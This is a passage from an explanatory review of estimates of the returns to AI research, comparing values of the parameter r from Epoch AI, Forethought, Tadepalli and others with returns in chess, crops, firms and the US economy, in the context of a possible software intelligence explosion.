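In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They counted papers instead of authors to give more weight to researchers who publish more. They estimate an r of 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning is also above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the range of the three central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

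The result for language models is the strongest sign in these data that returns in AI exceed 1, because even the lower end of its interval is above 1. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the input and output figures, and Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about both.

Their main doubt about the input is that paper counts miss spillovers from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, commonly uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to work in computer vision. A count of papers on language processing leaves that work out. Adding all computer vision papers would be no better, since many have nothing to do with language models. Paper counts also omit much of the labour of training models, which does not always lead to a publication.

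Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on staff and compute at OpenAI, and estimated r from it by dividing growth rates. This measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI draws on. They think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, in which case a broader measure would give a higher r. They also mention an argument for a smaller correction, which is that methods invented outside the large companies may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

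The output figures are no more reliable. Each field has only one average growth rate, so the method has to assume that progress was constant. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. But that index also rises when developers use more compute, so it cannot show whether efficiency accelerated.

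Agreement between published rates of progress is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, considers three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. It argues that the two estimates for training are misleading, for different reasons, and that the third is about the cost of running models and mostly reflects distillation from larger ones.

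The separate exponents also look wrong. In all four fields that Erdil and colleagues fitted with a single observation, the median λ is above 1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the growth rate. That is hard to reconcile with the duplication found in other research, and Ho and Whitfill call it unrealistic. They hope that r is still reasonably accurate, since the data constrain the ratio of the exponents better than each exponent separately.

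### Selection bias in measured efficiency

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a problem with the efficiency figures themselves. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models implies that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. In practice, the quality of methods varies, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments.

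A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Ignore model size, and suppose that

log(prediction error) = constant − b × log(data) − c × year.

Here c measures how fast the error falls each year with the quantity of data held fixed, and b measures how fast it falls as data increase. The annual rate of progress is c/b, the growth in data that would have had the same effect as a year of better methods. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression counts some of the effect of their methods as an effect of data. The estimate of b is then too high and that of c too low, so progress looks slower than it was. If they use less data, the bias reverses and progress looks faster than it was.

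Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with strong engineers may have both the best methods and the largest datasets. But a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data.

To see how large the bias could be, he ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the original study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed methods vary between developers.

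Some evidence suggests that the real bias overstates progress. The value of b is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression by Ho and colleagues. If selection explained the whole gap, the regression would overstate progress by a factor of roughly nine. Whitfill presents this as a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

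On a steady path, any such error changes r in the same proportion. An r of 1.89 would fall to about 0.91 if progress had been overstated as much as in the second simulation, and rise to about 5.2 if it had been understated as much as in the first. An overstatement by a factor of nine would reduce it to 0.21. The 90% intervals do not include this uncertainty. The chess estimate largely avoids the problem because the Stockfish project measures the strength of each version directly.

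### Compute for experiments, and the trials that could help

Even an accurate r from past data might not apply if research conditions change. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, while forecasters apply it to research efforts that might grow many times over within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much work can go on in parallel, so it implies that a large enough team would make unlimited progress almost at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research can achieve, but that version is harder to estimate.

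Compute is the more immediate concern, because researchers may need to test ideas in experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If so, estimates based on counts of papers overstate researchers' contribution, because part of the progress depended on growing experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They found that the two can substitute for each other if experiments need not grow with the largest models, but that each is of little use without the other if experiments must grow. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

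Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing records will add little, and propose experiments instead:

- To find out how much progress comes from better data, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, changing one at a time.
- To measure the importance of compute, a laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find.
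- To see whether cheap experiments are enough, researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in larger ones.

Random assignment would also deal with Whitfill's selection problem, since developers would no longer choose their compute based on how good their methods were. The drawback is that confirming a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

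The experiments had not settled the matter by September 2026, when Chan and colleagues described the evidence on compute as mixed. They cite no trial with randomly assigned budgets. On the third question, they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but that they may still learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scales. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

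## Estimates from growth rates at the AI frontier

AI companies don't publish the year-by-year records of research and efficiency that fitting the Jones law would require. To get a value of r for the laboratories that train the most capable models, analysts use the naive method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input:

r = g_F / g_I.

The growth rates used to calculate r must be logarithmic. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Dividing the percentages (200% by 100%) would incorrectly give 2. Growth rates below are natural logarithms per year unless marked with a percentage sign, so 0.69 is a doubling, 1.10 a tripling and 2.30 a tenfold increase.

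### What the ratio assumes

The ratio equals λ/β only on a steady path, which economists call balanced growth. Cunningham and colleagues derive the more general relation, in which the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at the proportional rate λ × g_I − β × g_F. Calling that rate h and rearranging gives

r = g_F / g_I + h / (β × g_I).

When progress is speeding up, h is positive and the simple ratio underestimates r. Suppose β is 0.5, research input grows at 0.86 a year, and the ratio is 1.07. If the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 10% a year, the true r is about 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues think algorithmic progress has been steady enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect this to last if AI pushes research off its steady path.

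Two averages aren't enough to tell whether a field is on that path. For Stockfish, dividing one average by the other gave 2.4, while the full fit gave 0.83, and finding the discrepancy required detailed records. Nobody outside the AI companies has such records for frontier models.

The two rates should also describe the same years, but they rarely do. In Tadepalli's calculation, the staff figures begin in late 2022, one efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency figures go back to 2012. Mixing periods can bias the estimate if either rate has changed. For example, if AI companies have hired faster since the release of ChatGPT than the field did before it, dividing the old rate of progress by the new rate of hiring makes r too low.

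### Combining staff with compute

Research input at a frontier laboratory has three main parts: staff, compute for experiments, and inference compute (here, compute for running trained models that help with the research). Weighting each part by its share S of spending gives

g_I = S_staff × g_staff + S_experiments × g_experiments + S_inference × g_inference.

The shares are poorly known. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They cite another that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. They point out that the second figure is a share of compute, not of total research spending, which includes salaries.

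This example weights staff at one third and compute at two thirds. The same paper reports that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff double each year, research input grows at (1/3 × 0.69) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.03. If they triple, it grows at 1.16. With efficiency tripling every year, r is 1.07 if staff double and 0.95 if they triple. The weights matter little here because staff and compute grow at similar rates.

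### Estimates that start from computer vision

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) put r for computer vision at about 2.5. Later work by Davidson and others instead starts from the value of about 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues fitted for the same field. *GATE* uses an r of 1.25 for software, taken from earlier estimates.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, estimates a range of 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson use the fitted values for vision and four other fields, along with a rough ratio for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees, their proxies for research input, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 4,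 a result they treat with great caution.

Eth and Davidson then argue that the true value of r for AI is higher than such figures suggest. They allow up to a doubling because better training algorithms combine with improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and with methods that make models run faster. They consider another doubling plausible because efficiency figures only partly capture new capabilities. After weighing all this, they judge that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing hardware stops growing.

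Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes similar adjustments one at a time. It estimates what r would be after AI had replaced human researchers, with compute held fixed. In this model, software "doubles" when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. The last column below shows what the final value of r would be without each adjustment.

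| Step | Factor | Running value of r | Final r without this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value for training vision models | – | 1.4 | – |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
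| Returns worsen by 2030 | × 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The evidence for these factors varies. The factor of two for capability is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The factor of 9/16 comes from replacing Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's sixteen-month one, on the view that OpenAI's method better excludes gains available only at new scales. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them, and that software covers three of the ten by 2030. The factors for post-training improvements and experimental compute are little more than informed guesses.

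The two upward steps multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward steps multiply it by 0.3, so r ends up close to its starting value. Davidson and Houlden set the bounds of their distribution at 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median of 1.2. Leaving out either upward step would put the median below 1.

They also give an estimate that counts only the efficiency of running models. They start again from 1.4, reduce it to about 1 because training efficiency does not fully carry over to running costs, and raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques such as distillation and lower numerical precision. But this estimate leaves out the three earlier downward adjustments, even though fixed compute and approaching limits should affect running efficiency too. Including all three would give roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

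### Estimates from the growth of AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues make the simplest calculation for the frontier. They use Ho and colleagues' finding that the efficiency of training language models roughly triples each year, and assume that staff and experimental compute also triple. Because every input grows at the same rate, the spending shares don't affect the result, and r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

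The ratio is exactly 1 partly because of rounding. Tadepalli converts the same finding by Ho and colleagues to a growth rate of 0.99, or 2.7-fold a year, which would make the ratio 0.90. The staff growth rate of ln 3 is the top of the reported range, and the 3.3-fold growth in compute covers AI chips worldwide, not the chips that laboratories use in research.

Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency growth:

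- The compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell at a rate of 1.17 a year. This figure comes from the prices of running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, after subtracting hardware improvements.
- The compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance fell at a rate of 0.99.
- The corresponding rate for training image-recognition models was 0.92.
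- The part of the gain in language-model training that does not depend on scale grew at only 0.09.

Tadepalli gives the first measure half the weight because it concerns the cost of running AI. Its data cover only a few models and a short period, so he gives the other three measures a sixth each. The weighted average is 0.92. For research input he uses 0.86, midway between 0.85 for OpenAI's staff and 0.88 for headcount across AI laboratories. The ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

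Other reasonable weights would put r below 1. Equal weights give an efficiency growth rate of 0.79 and an r of 0.92. Keeping Tadepalli's weights but taking a geometric mean gives a growth rate of 0.71 and an r of 0.83, because a geometric mean is more sensitive to the single very low figure. If he had dropped that figure and divided its weight between the other two training measures, r would have been 1.24.

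The six estimates draw on overlapping data:

| Work | r | Main inputs | Data shared with other rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | About 2.5 | Progress in computer vision | Same field as the next two |
| Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | Fitted values for vision and other software, raised by judgement | Epoch AI's vision data |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Fitted value for vision, adjusted in five steps | Epoch AI's vision data |
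| *GATE* | 1.25 | Earlier estimates | No data of its own |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | Efficiency 1.10; staff and compute 1.10 | Language-model efficiency and laboratory headcount, both also in Tadepalli |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Efficiency 0.92; staff 0.86 | Vision, language-model efficiency and headcount |

Only Tadepalli's figure for the cost of running models and his scale-independent figure are new relative to the other rows, and they differ by a factor of 13.

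### How much the measure of efficiency matters

The next table uses the same growth rate for research input, 0.86 a year, and changes only the measure of efficiency. The rates come from studies cited by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, scale-independent part only, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Language-model training at small scale | 0.41 | 0.5 |
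| Language-model training, scale-dependent part included, 2012–2023 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Image-recognition training | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Training a model to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Language-model training, Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| All stages of building a model, 2025 estimate | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| All stages of building a model, 2026 estimate | 2.30 | 2.7 |

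The first and third rows come from the same experiments, in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older network designs with and without certain innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier compute. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over eleven years, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. Whether r is 0.1 or 0.9 therefore depends on whether those changes count. They count for a company that keeps training larger models, but may not for one whose compute has stopped growing.

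The newest estimate, 2.30, is also the highest. It corresponds to a tenfold gain every year, a figure Cunningham and colleagues take from a 2026 essay by Anson Ho. It covers both the initial training run and later training, so it is higher than the older figures partly because it counts more kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so efficiency figures for recent years are uncertain too.

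Prices are more up to date. The raw price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Tadepalli does not use these figures because they also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and the practice of spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Even his adjusted figure has a wide 90% interval, from a 1.5-fold to a 6.8-fold improvement a year. That range alone would put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2.

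Tadepalli measured how much this uncertainty matters by drawing 200,000 random combinations of his inputs and checking whether AI progress would become self-sustaining in each. In his model, that also requires fast enough growth in capability. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in that yes-or-no outcome. Learning the growth of research input would remove 11%, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. AI progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

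Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose. Efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02 in 95% of his draws, so the lowest and highest rates in the table above fall outside that range. The rate of 0.09 contributes to his average but almost never occurs in the simulation. If it is the right rate for fixed compute, both the 45% and the interval of 0.45 to 2.52 understate how much the estimate of returns depends on how efficiency is measured.

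### How much the measure of research input matters

Now hold efficiency growth at 0.92 and vary the input.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at AI companies, if they double each year | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Staff at frontier laboratories, Tadepalli's baseline | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| Staff at frontier laboratories, if they triple each year | 1.10 | 0.8 |
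| Staff and spending on experimental compute | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Worldwide stock of AI chips | 1.19 | 0.8 |
| Staff and quantity of experimental compute | 1.33 | 0.7 |

Most of these values are fairly close to 1, but the first is not. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Frontier laboratories can grow faster than that by hiring people who already work on AI elsewhere. If those people's earlier work also helped the frontier, r is higher than 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues note that headcount also includes employees who do no research. If a company's sales staff grew faster than its research staff, the estimate of r would again be too low.

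The figure of 1.15 is the upper end of Tadepalli's range for the growth of research input. It gives two thirds of the weight to compute and one third to staff, and it measures compute by spending, which grew 3.7-fold a year. Tadepalli estimates elsewhere that the amount of compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Adjusting for this to measure the quantity of compute raises the growth of research input to 1.33 and lowers r from 0.80 to 0.69.

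He prefers the staff figure because his model covers the supply of human and artificial labour and doesn't include experimental compute. But if experiments are an essential input, staff growth alone is too small a denominator, so 1.07 is too high.

### AI systems as a growing part of the input

AI systems now do some of the research, and none of the input measures in the last table counts their work separately. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research over the period he studied, so that growth in human labour is close to growth in research input. That assumption is safer for 2023 than for 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

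Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research input is now growing much faster. But they keep ln 3 in their calculation, because inference is probably still a small part of research spending and their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

In their formula, a rise in the share of research compute going to inference does not by itself make research input grow faster. When a laboratory moves chips from experiments to coding agents, the inference term rises and the experiments term falls. A chip costs the same in either use, so the changes cancel, and the two terms together grow only as fast as total research compute. Research input grows faster than this only if chips contribute more to research when they run agents. They may well do so, since a laboratory would be unlikely to shift its compute so quickly between two equally productive uses. But the spending weights are valid only if an extra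 dollar buys the same amount of research from every input, which is not true during such a shift.

Better models also do more research with the same inference compute, which neither headcount nor the number of chips measures. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such gains hard to interpret. If AI had doubled researchers' output over two years, the effective labour supply would have grown by an extra 0.35 a year. Adding that to Tadepalli's 0.86 a year would lower r from 1.07 to 0.76.

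A rapid rise in AI's contribution also takes research off the steady path. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and that research input and efficiency both grow at 1.1 a year. AI then raises the growth rate of research input to 2.2, while staff and compute go on growing at 1.1. Efficiency growth responds gradually:

| Time since the change | Efficiency growth | Ratio if input includes AI's work | Ratio if input leaves it out |
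|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 years | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

An analyst who correctly counts AI's work will at first estimate too low a value, because efficiency hasn't yet risen in line with the extra research. An analyst who counts only staff and compute will start with the right value, but the estimate will drift towards 2 as progress that came from AI is credited to staff and compute. The true r doesn't change in either case. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return to research away from the steady path as future work. They also ask AI companies to publish their spending on inference for research, which would let analysts include AI's work in the denominator.

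## Whether values near one are a real pattern

The AI estimates are too rough to tell a returns parameter of 1 from one of 0.5 or 2, so the case for a pattern depends partly on other fields. On the forum LessWrong, Ege Erdil observed that in many fields about half of the improvement comes from using more resources and about half from using them more efficiently. This claim is called parity.

Equal shares of progress imply a value of r only with an extra assumption about how spending grows. In Erdil's model, spending on resources and spending on research grow at the same rate, so each accounts for a share of progress proportional to its own r. Accumulated spending on resources has an r of 1, so if efficiency supplies a share s of progress, its r is s/(1 − s). This gives an r of 1 for an even split, 0.67 for a share of 40% and 0.33 for a share of 25%.

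### Shares of progress in different fields

Erdil's first case is his own work with Tamay Besiroglu on computer vision. They attribute 60% of the improvement between 2012 and 2022 to more compute and data, and 40% to better algorithms.

Erdil's chess example runs from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, to 2015. On 1997 consumer hardware, the software of that year reached a rating of about 2,500 Elo points. A much later program, Stockfish 8, would have reached about 3,000 on the same hardware and about 3,400 on 2015 hardware. Better software therefore added 500 points and better hardware 400, a split of 56% to 44%. Upgrading the hardware before the software could give a different split if old programs gain more or less than new ones from a faster machine, but Erdil gives no rating for 1997 software on a 2015 computer.

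For economic growth, he cites work by Bosworth and Collins on China and India, where growth in output per worker often divides about evenly between capital per worker and TFP. He mentions that more pessimistic estimates for China put the split at 75% to 25%, and regards even that as comparable. Estimates for China vary more widely than that. Erdil and colleagues report that Bosworth and Collins, using official figures, found TFP growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another widely used dataset puts it near zero.

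Grace (2013) had noticed something similar in computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covers logic solvers, game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulation, mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, though the data were often noisy. If both are counted in doublings, algorithms supplied a third to a half of the total.

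Some of the examples in a draft of her report favoured software more strongly. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* quotes a case in which calculations became 43 million times faster, a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. For sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero), hardware gave four orders of magnitude and software six. For the N-body problem (calculating the motion of many objects under each other's gravity), hardware gave seven and software ten.

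The table lists these cases alongside three from AI. The last column is the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the resource gain.

| Field | Resources | Efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 60% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Chess programs, 1997–2015 | 44% | 56% | 1.3 |
| China, pessimistic estimate | 75% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Grace's six fields | 50–67% | 33–50% | 0.5–1.0 |
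| Calculations that became 43 million times faster | 39% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear systems, 25 years | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| N-body problem, 30 years | 41% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | 58% | 42% | 0.7 |
| METR's time horizon | 54% | 46% | 0.9 |
| Largest AI experiments, 2012–2018 | 80% | 20% | 0.3 |

The row for language models comes from the factors of a million and 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. For the time horizon, Whitfill and others attribute 46% of the growth to algorithms, the same share Tadepalli uses. The last row, from Hernandez and Brown, is the most uneven of the AI cases, but it compares efficiency in image recognition with compute for experiments in any part of AI.

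Efficiency gains in vision also come from better use of data. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, over 75% of the algorithmic progress helped researchers use compute more effectively, and the rest helped them do the same with data. The summary also notes that Hernandez and Brown's method is sensitive to the exact benchmark and performance threshold used.

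Most of these ratios are within a factor of two of 1, and all are within a factor of four. But a split can look even when the underlying returns differ a lot. If a split of 75% to 25% counts as comparable, so does any ratio from 1/3 to 3.

An even split between software and hardware is also weak evidence that r is near 1. The whole electronics industry, not chess programmers, paid for the faster processors that chess programs used. Erdil accepts that this kind of progress falls outside his model because nobody directed it at the problem in question. SAT solvers have an even split by construction, yet their r comes out at 3.5 or more because research on them grew slowly.

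### Returns in the wider economy

Bloom and colleagues studied far more than software, and chose their cases without regard to parity. According to a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team chose cases mainly by whether they could match a measure of output with the research behind it. For example, they dropped the falling price of light because they could not construct a series covering everything from electric generators to LEDs.

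For each case, Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate of decline in research productivity by the growth rate of output. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so β is 0.2. They set λ at 1, which makes r equal to 1/β. On a steady path, if λ were 0.75 instead, β would also be a quarter lower and r would be unchanged.

| Case | Period | β | r |
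|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −0.9 or 2.5 | none, or 0.40 |
| Listed firms, four measures of output | Three decades | 0.9–1.8 | 0.56–1.1 |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |

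The highest value is about 36 times the lowest. Medicine has no entry because Bloom and colleagues did not measure its output as an exponential growth rate, so its β would depend on the units. The negative β for cotton means that research productivity rose, so there is no steady path for r to describe.

Each crop has two values of β because Bloom and colleagues counted research on breeding and bioengineering both alone and together with research on crop protection. The narrower count grew faster and gives lower returns. An OECD essay points out that a still broader count, American agricultural research as a whole, stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Constant research that produces constant absolute gains implies a β of 1, and with λ at 1, r is also 1. So r for corn is either about 0.2 or about 1, depending on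 whether work on other crops and other farming problems counts as research on corn.

Firms are the only group in the table with r near 1, and their data are the least direct. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, employment, market value or sales per worker as a stand-in for a firm's ideas, although all four can change for other reasons. They also kept only decades in which the firm grew, reasoning that innovation does not cause shrinkage. For sales over three decades, this left 469 firms. When they instead kept the negative growth rates and raised every rate below 1% to 1%, the sample grew to 986. Research productivity fell steeply in both samples, but removing so many unsuccessful firms is likely to raise measured output growth, and therefore r.

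A newer study gives reason to doubt that such measures are about ideas. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes its abstract, which describes 45 years of data on patenting by American firms. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, and the response of patents to research is flat or rising. If patents are ideas, and each one is a proportional improvement, research productivity has not fallen in these firms and their r cannot be near 1. However, Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without a change in the underlying research.

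### Testing parity on the American economy

Erdil thinks the value for the whole economy supports parity, even though it is well below 1. Capital's contribution to national output has an r of about 0.3, because its weight is about 0.3. If efficiency and resources have equal returns, r for TFP should also be about 0.3, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 0.29.

This comparison is only valid if productivity is in the right units. Economists write the production function in two common ways:

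Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, or Y = K^0.3 × (B × L)^0.7,

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. A multiplies all output, while B multiplies only labour. Since A equals B^0.7, r for A is 0.7 times r for B. Bloom and colleagues use B in part of their theory, but their data since 1950 are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for multifactor productivity, which corresponds to A. So 0.29 is the right number to compare with capital's 0.3. Had it been an estimate for B, the comparable value would have been about 0.2.

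A second problem is that research input and capital investment are measured in different units. Bloom and colleagues measure research input by the number of skilled workers that research spending could hire, which grew by 4.3% a year, while capital accumulates from investment measured in goods. If skilled wages rose about 2% a year faster than prices, research spending measured in goods grew by about 6.3% a year. Dividing TFP growth of 1.5% a year by 4.3% gives an r of 0.35, and dividing it by 6.3% gives 0.24. Neither is far from 0.3, so the returns roughly match, but the near-exact match that Erdil reports depends on measuring the two kinds of investment differently.

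The shares of growth match much less well. When growth is steady, capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker. TFP growth of 1.5% a year then goes with output growth per worker of 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1%. Capital supplies 0.3 × 2.1, or about 0.6 percentage points, of this, so the split is 70% productivity to 30% capital. This split assumes steady growth, and actual splits differ from decade to decade. Some economists also count the extra capital that productivity makes worth buying as part of productivity's contribution, which would then account for all of steady growth per worker.

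Roughly equal returns produce such unequal shares because capital investment and research spending grew at different rates. On the steady path, if the workforce grows by 1% a year, capital investment grows by about 3% a year, half the rate of research spending. But in China and India, capital grew quickly as the economies caught up with richer ones, which helps explain why their shares are closer to even.

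### Less able researchers

The estimate for TFP may be much too low. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that part of the apparent fall in research productivity comes from a decline in researchers' average ability. The number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would have been less productive on average.

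Nobody records researchers' ability, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They combined a survey of college graduates' main activities at work with census data back to 1960. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Earnings among researchers had also become more unequal, as one would expect if the group had expanded to include less able people. A model fitted to these facts implies that average ability fell by 49%. The expansion of college education accounts for most of the fall, while a change in the kinds of graduates who chose research slightly raised the average.

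Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, does not remove this effect. When researchers become less able, their average wage rises more slowly than the wage for a given level of ability, so dividing spending by the average wage gives something close to a headcount. To correct roughly for a version of this problem, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth in their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), which lowers β for the economy to 2.5 and raises r to 0.40.

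Ekerdt and Wu find a larger effect. With a simple headcount, their data give a β of 1.8, or an r of 0.56. Correcting for ability multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85, and since long-run growth is proportional to r in these models, r rises to about 1.03. The correction lowers β by about 0.8. Ekerdt and Wu put β in the published version of Bloom and colleagues' article at 3.1. Subtracting the same amount from that would raise r from 0.32 to only about 0.44, although the two estimates cover different periods.

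All this assumes that ability in the population follows a fixed log-normal distribution. Some independent evidence supports the direction of the effect. Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish research which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment.

If the correction is right and the true r for TFP is about 1, the American economy is another case with a value near one, which supports one version of the pattern. But its returns are then more than three times those of capital's contribution, which weakens the other version, because the two no longer show the agreement that Erdil offered as confirmation of parity.

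### How surprising the cluster is

Whether a cluster needs an explanation depends on what we would have expected without one. Suppose r could be anything from 0.1 to 10, with equal probability for equal ratios, so that a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 5 and 10. The range within a factor of two of 1, from 0.5 to 2, covers a ratio of 4 out of a total ratio of 100. The probability of landing there is

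log 4 / log 100 = 0.30.

So 30% of fields would look "near one" by chance. If r could be anything from 0.01 to 100, the figure would be 15%.

Four of the five fitted values for software, all but the one for SAT solvers, fall in this range. If each value had a 30% chance of falling in the range, at least four of the five would do so about 3% of the time, which looks like good evidence of a pattern.

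The result is fragile, though. All except the chess estimate depend on a prior that pulls values towards 1. Dividing growth rates avoids the prior but puts chess at 2.4. Now only three out of five are in the range, and chance would produce at least that many about 16% of the time. (For chess, the full fit is more reliable than division, so the truth is probably somewhere between these two counts.)

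Bloom and colleagues' results don't seem to include an unusual number of values near one. If we count chips, crops, firms and the whole economy as four cases, only one of them, firms, has values between 0.5 and 2, which is about what chance would produce.

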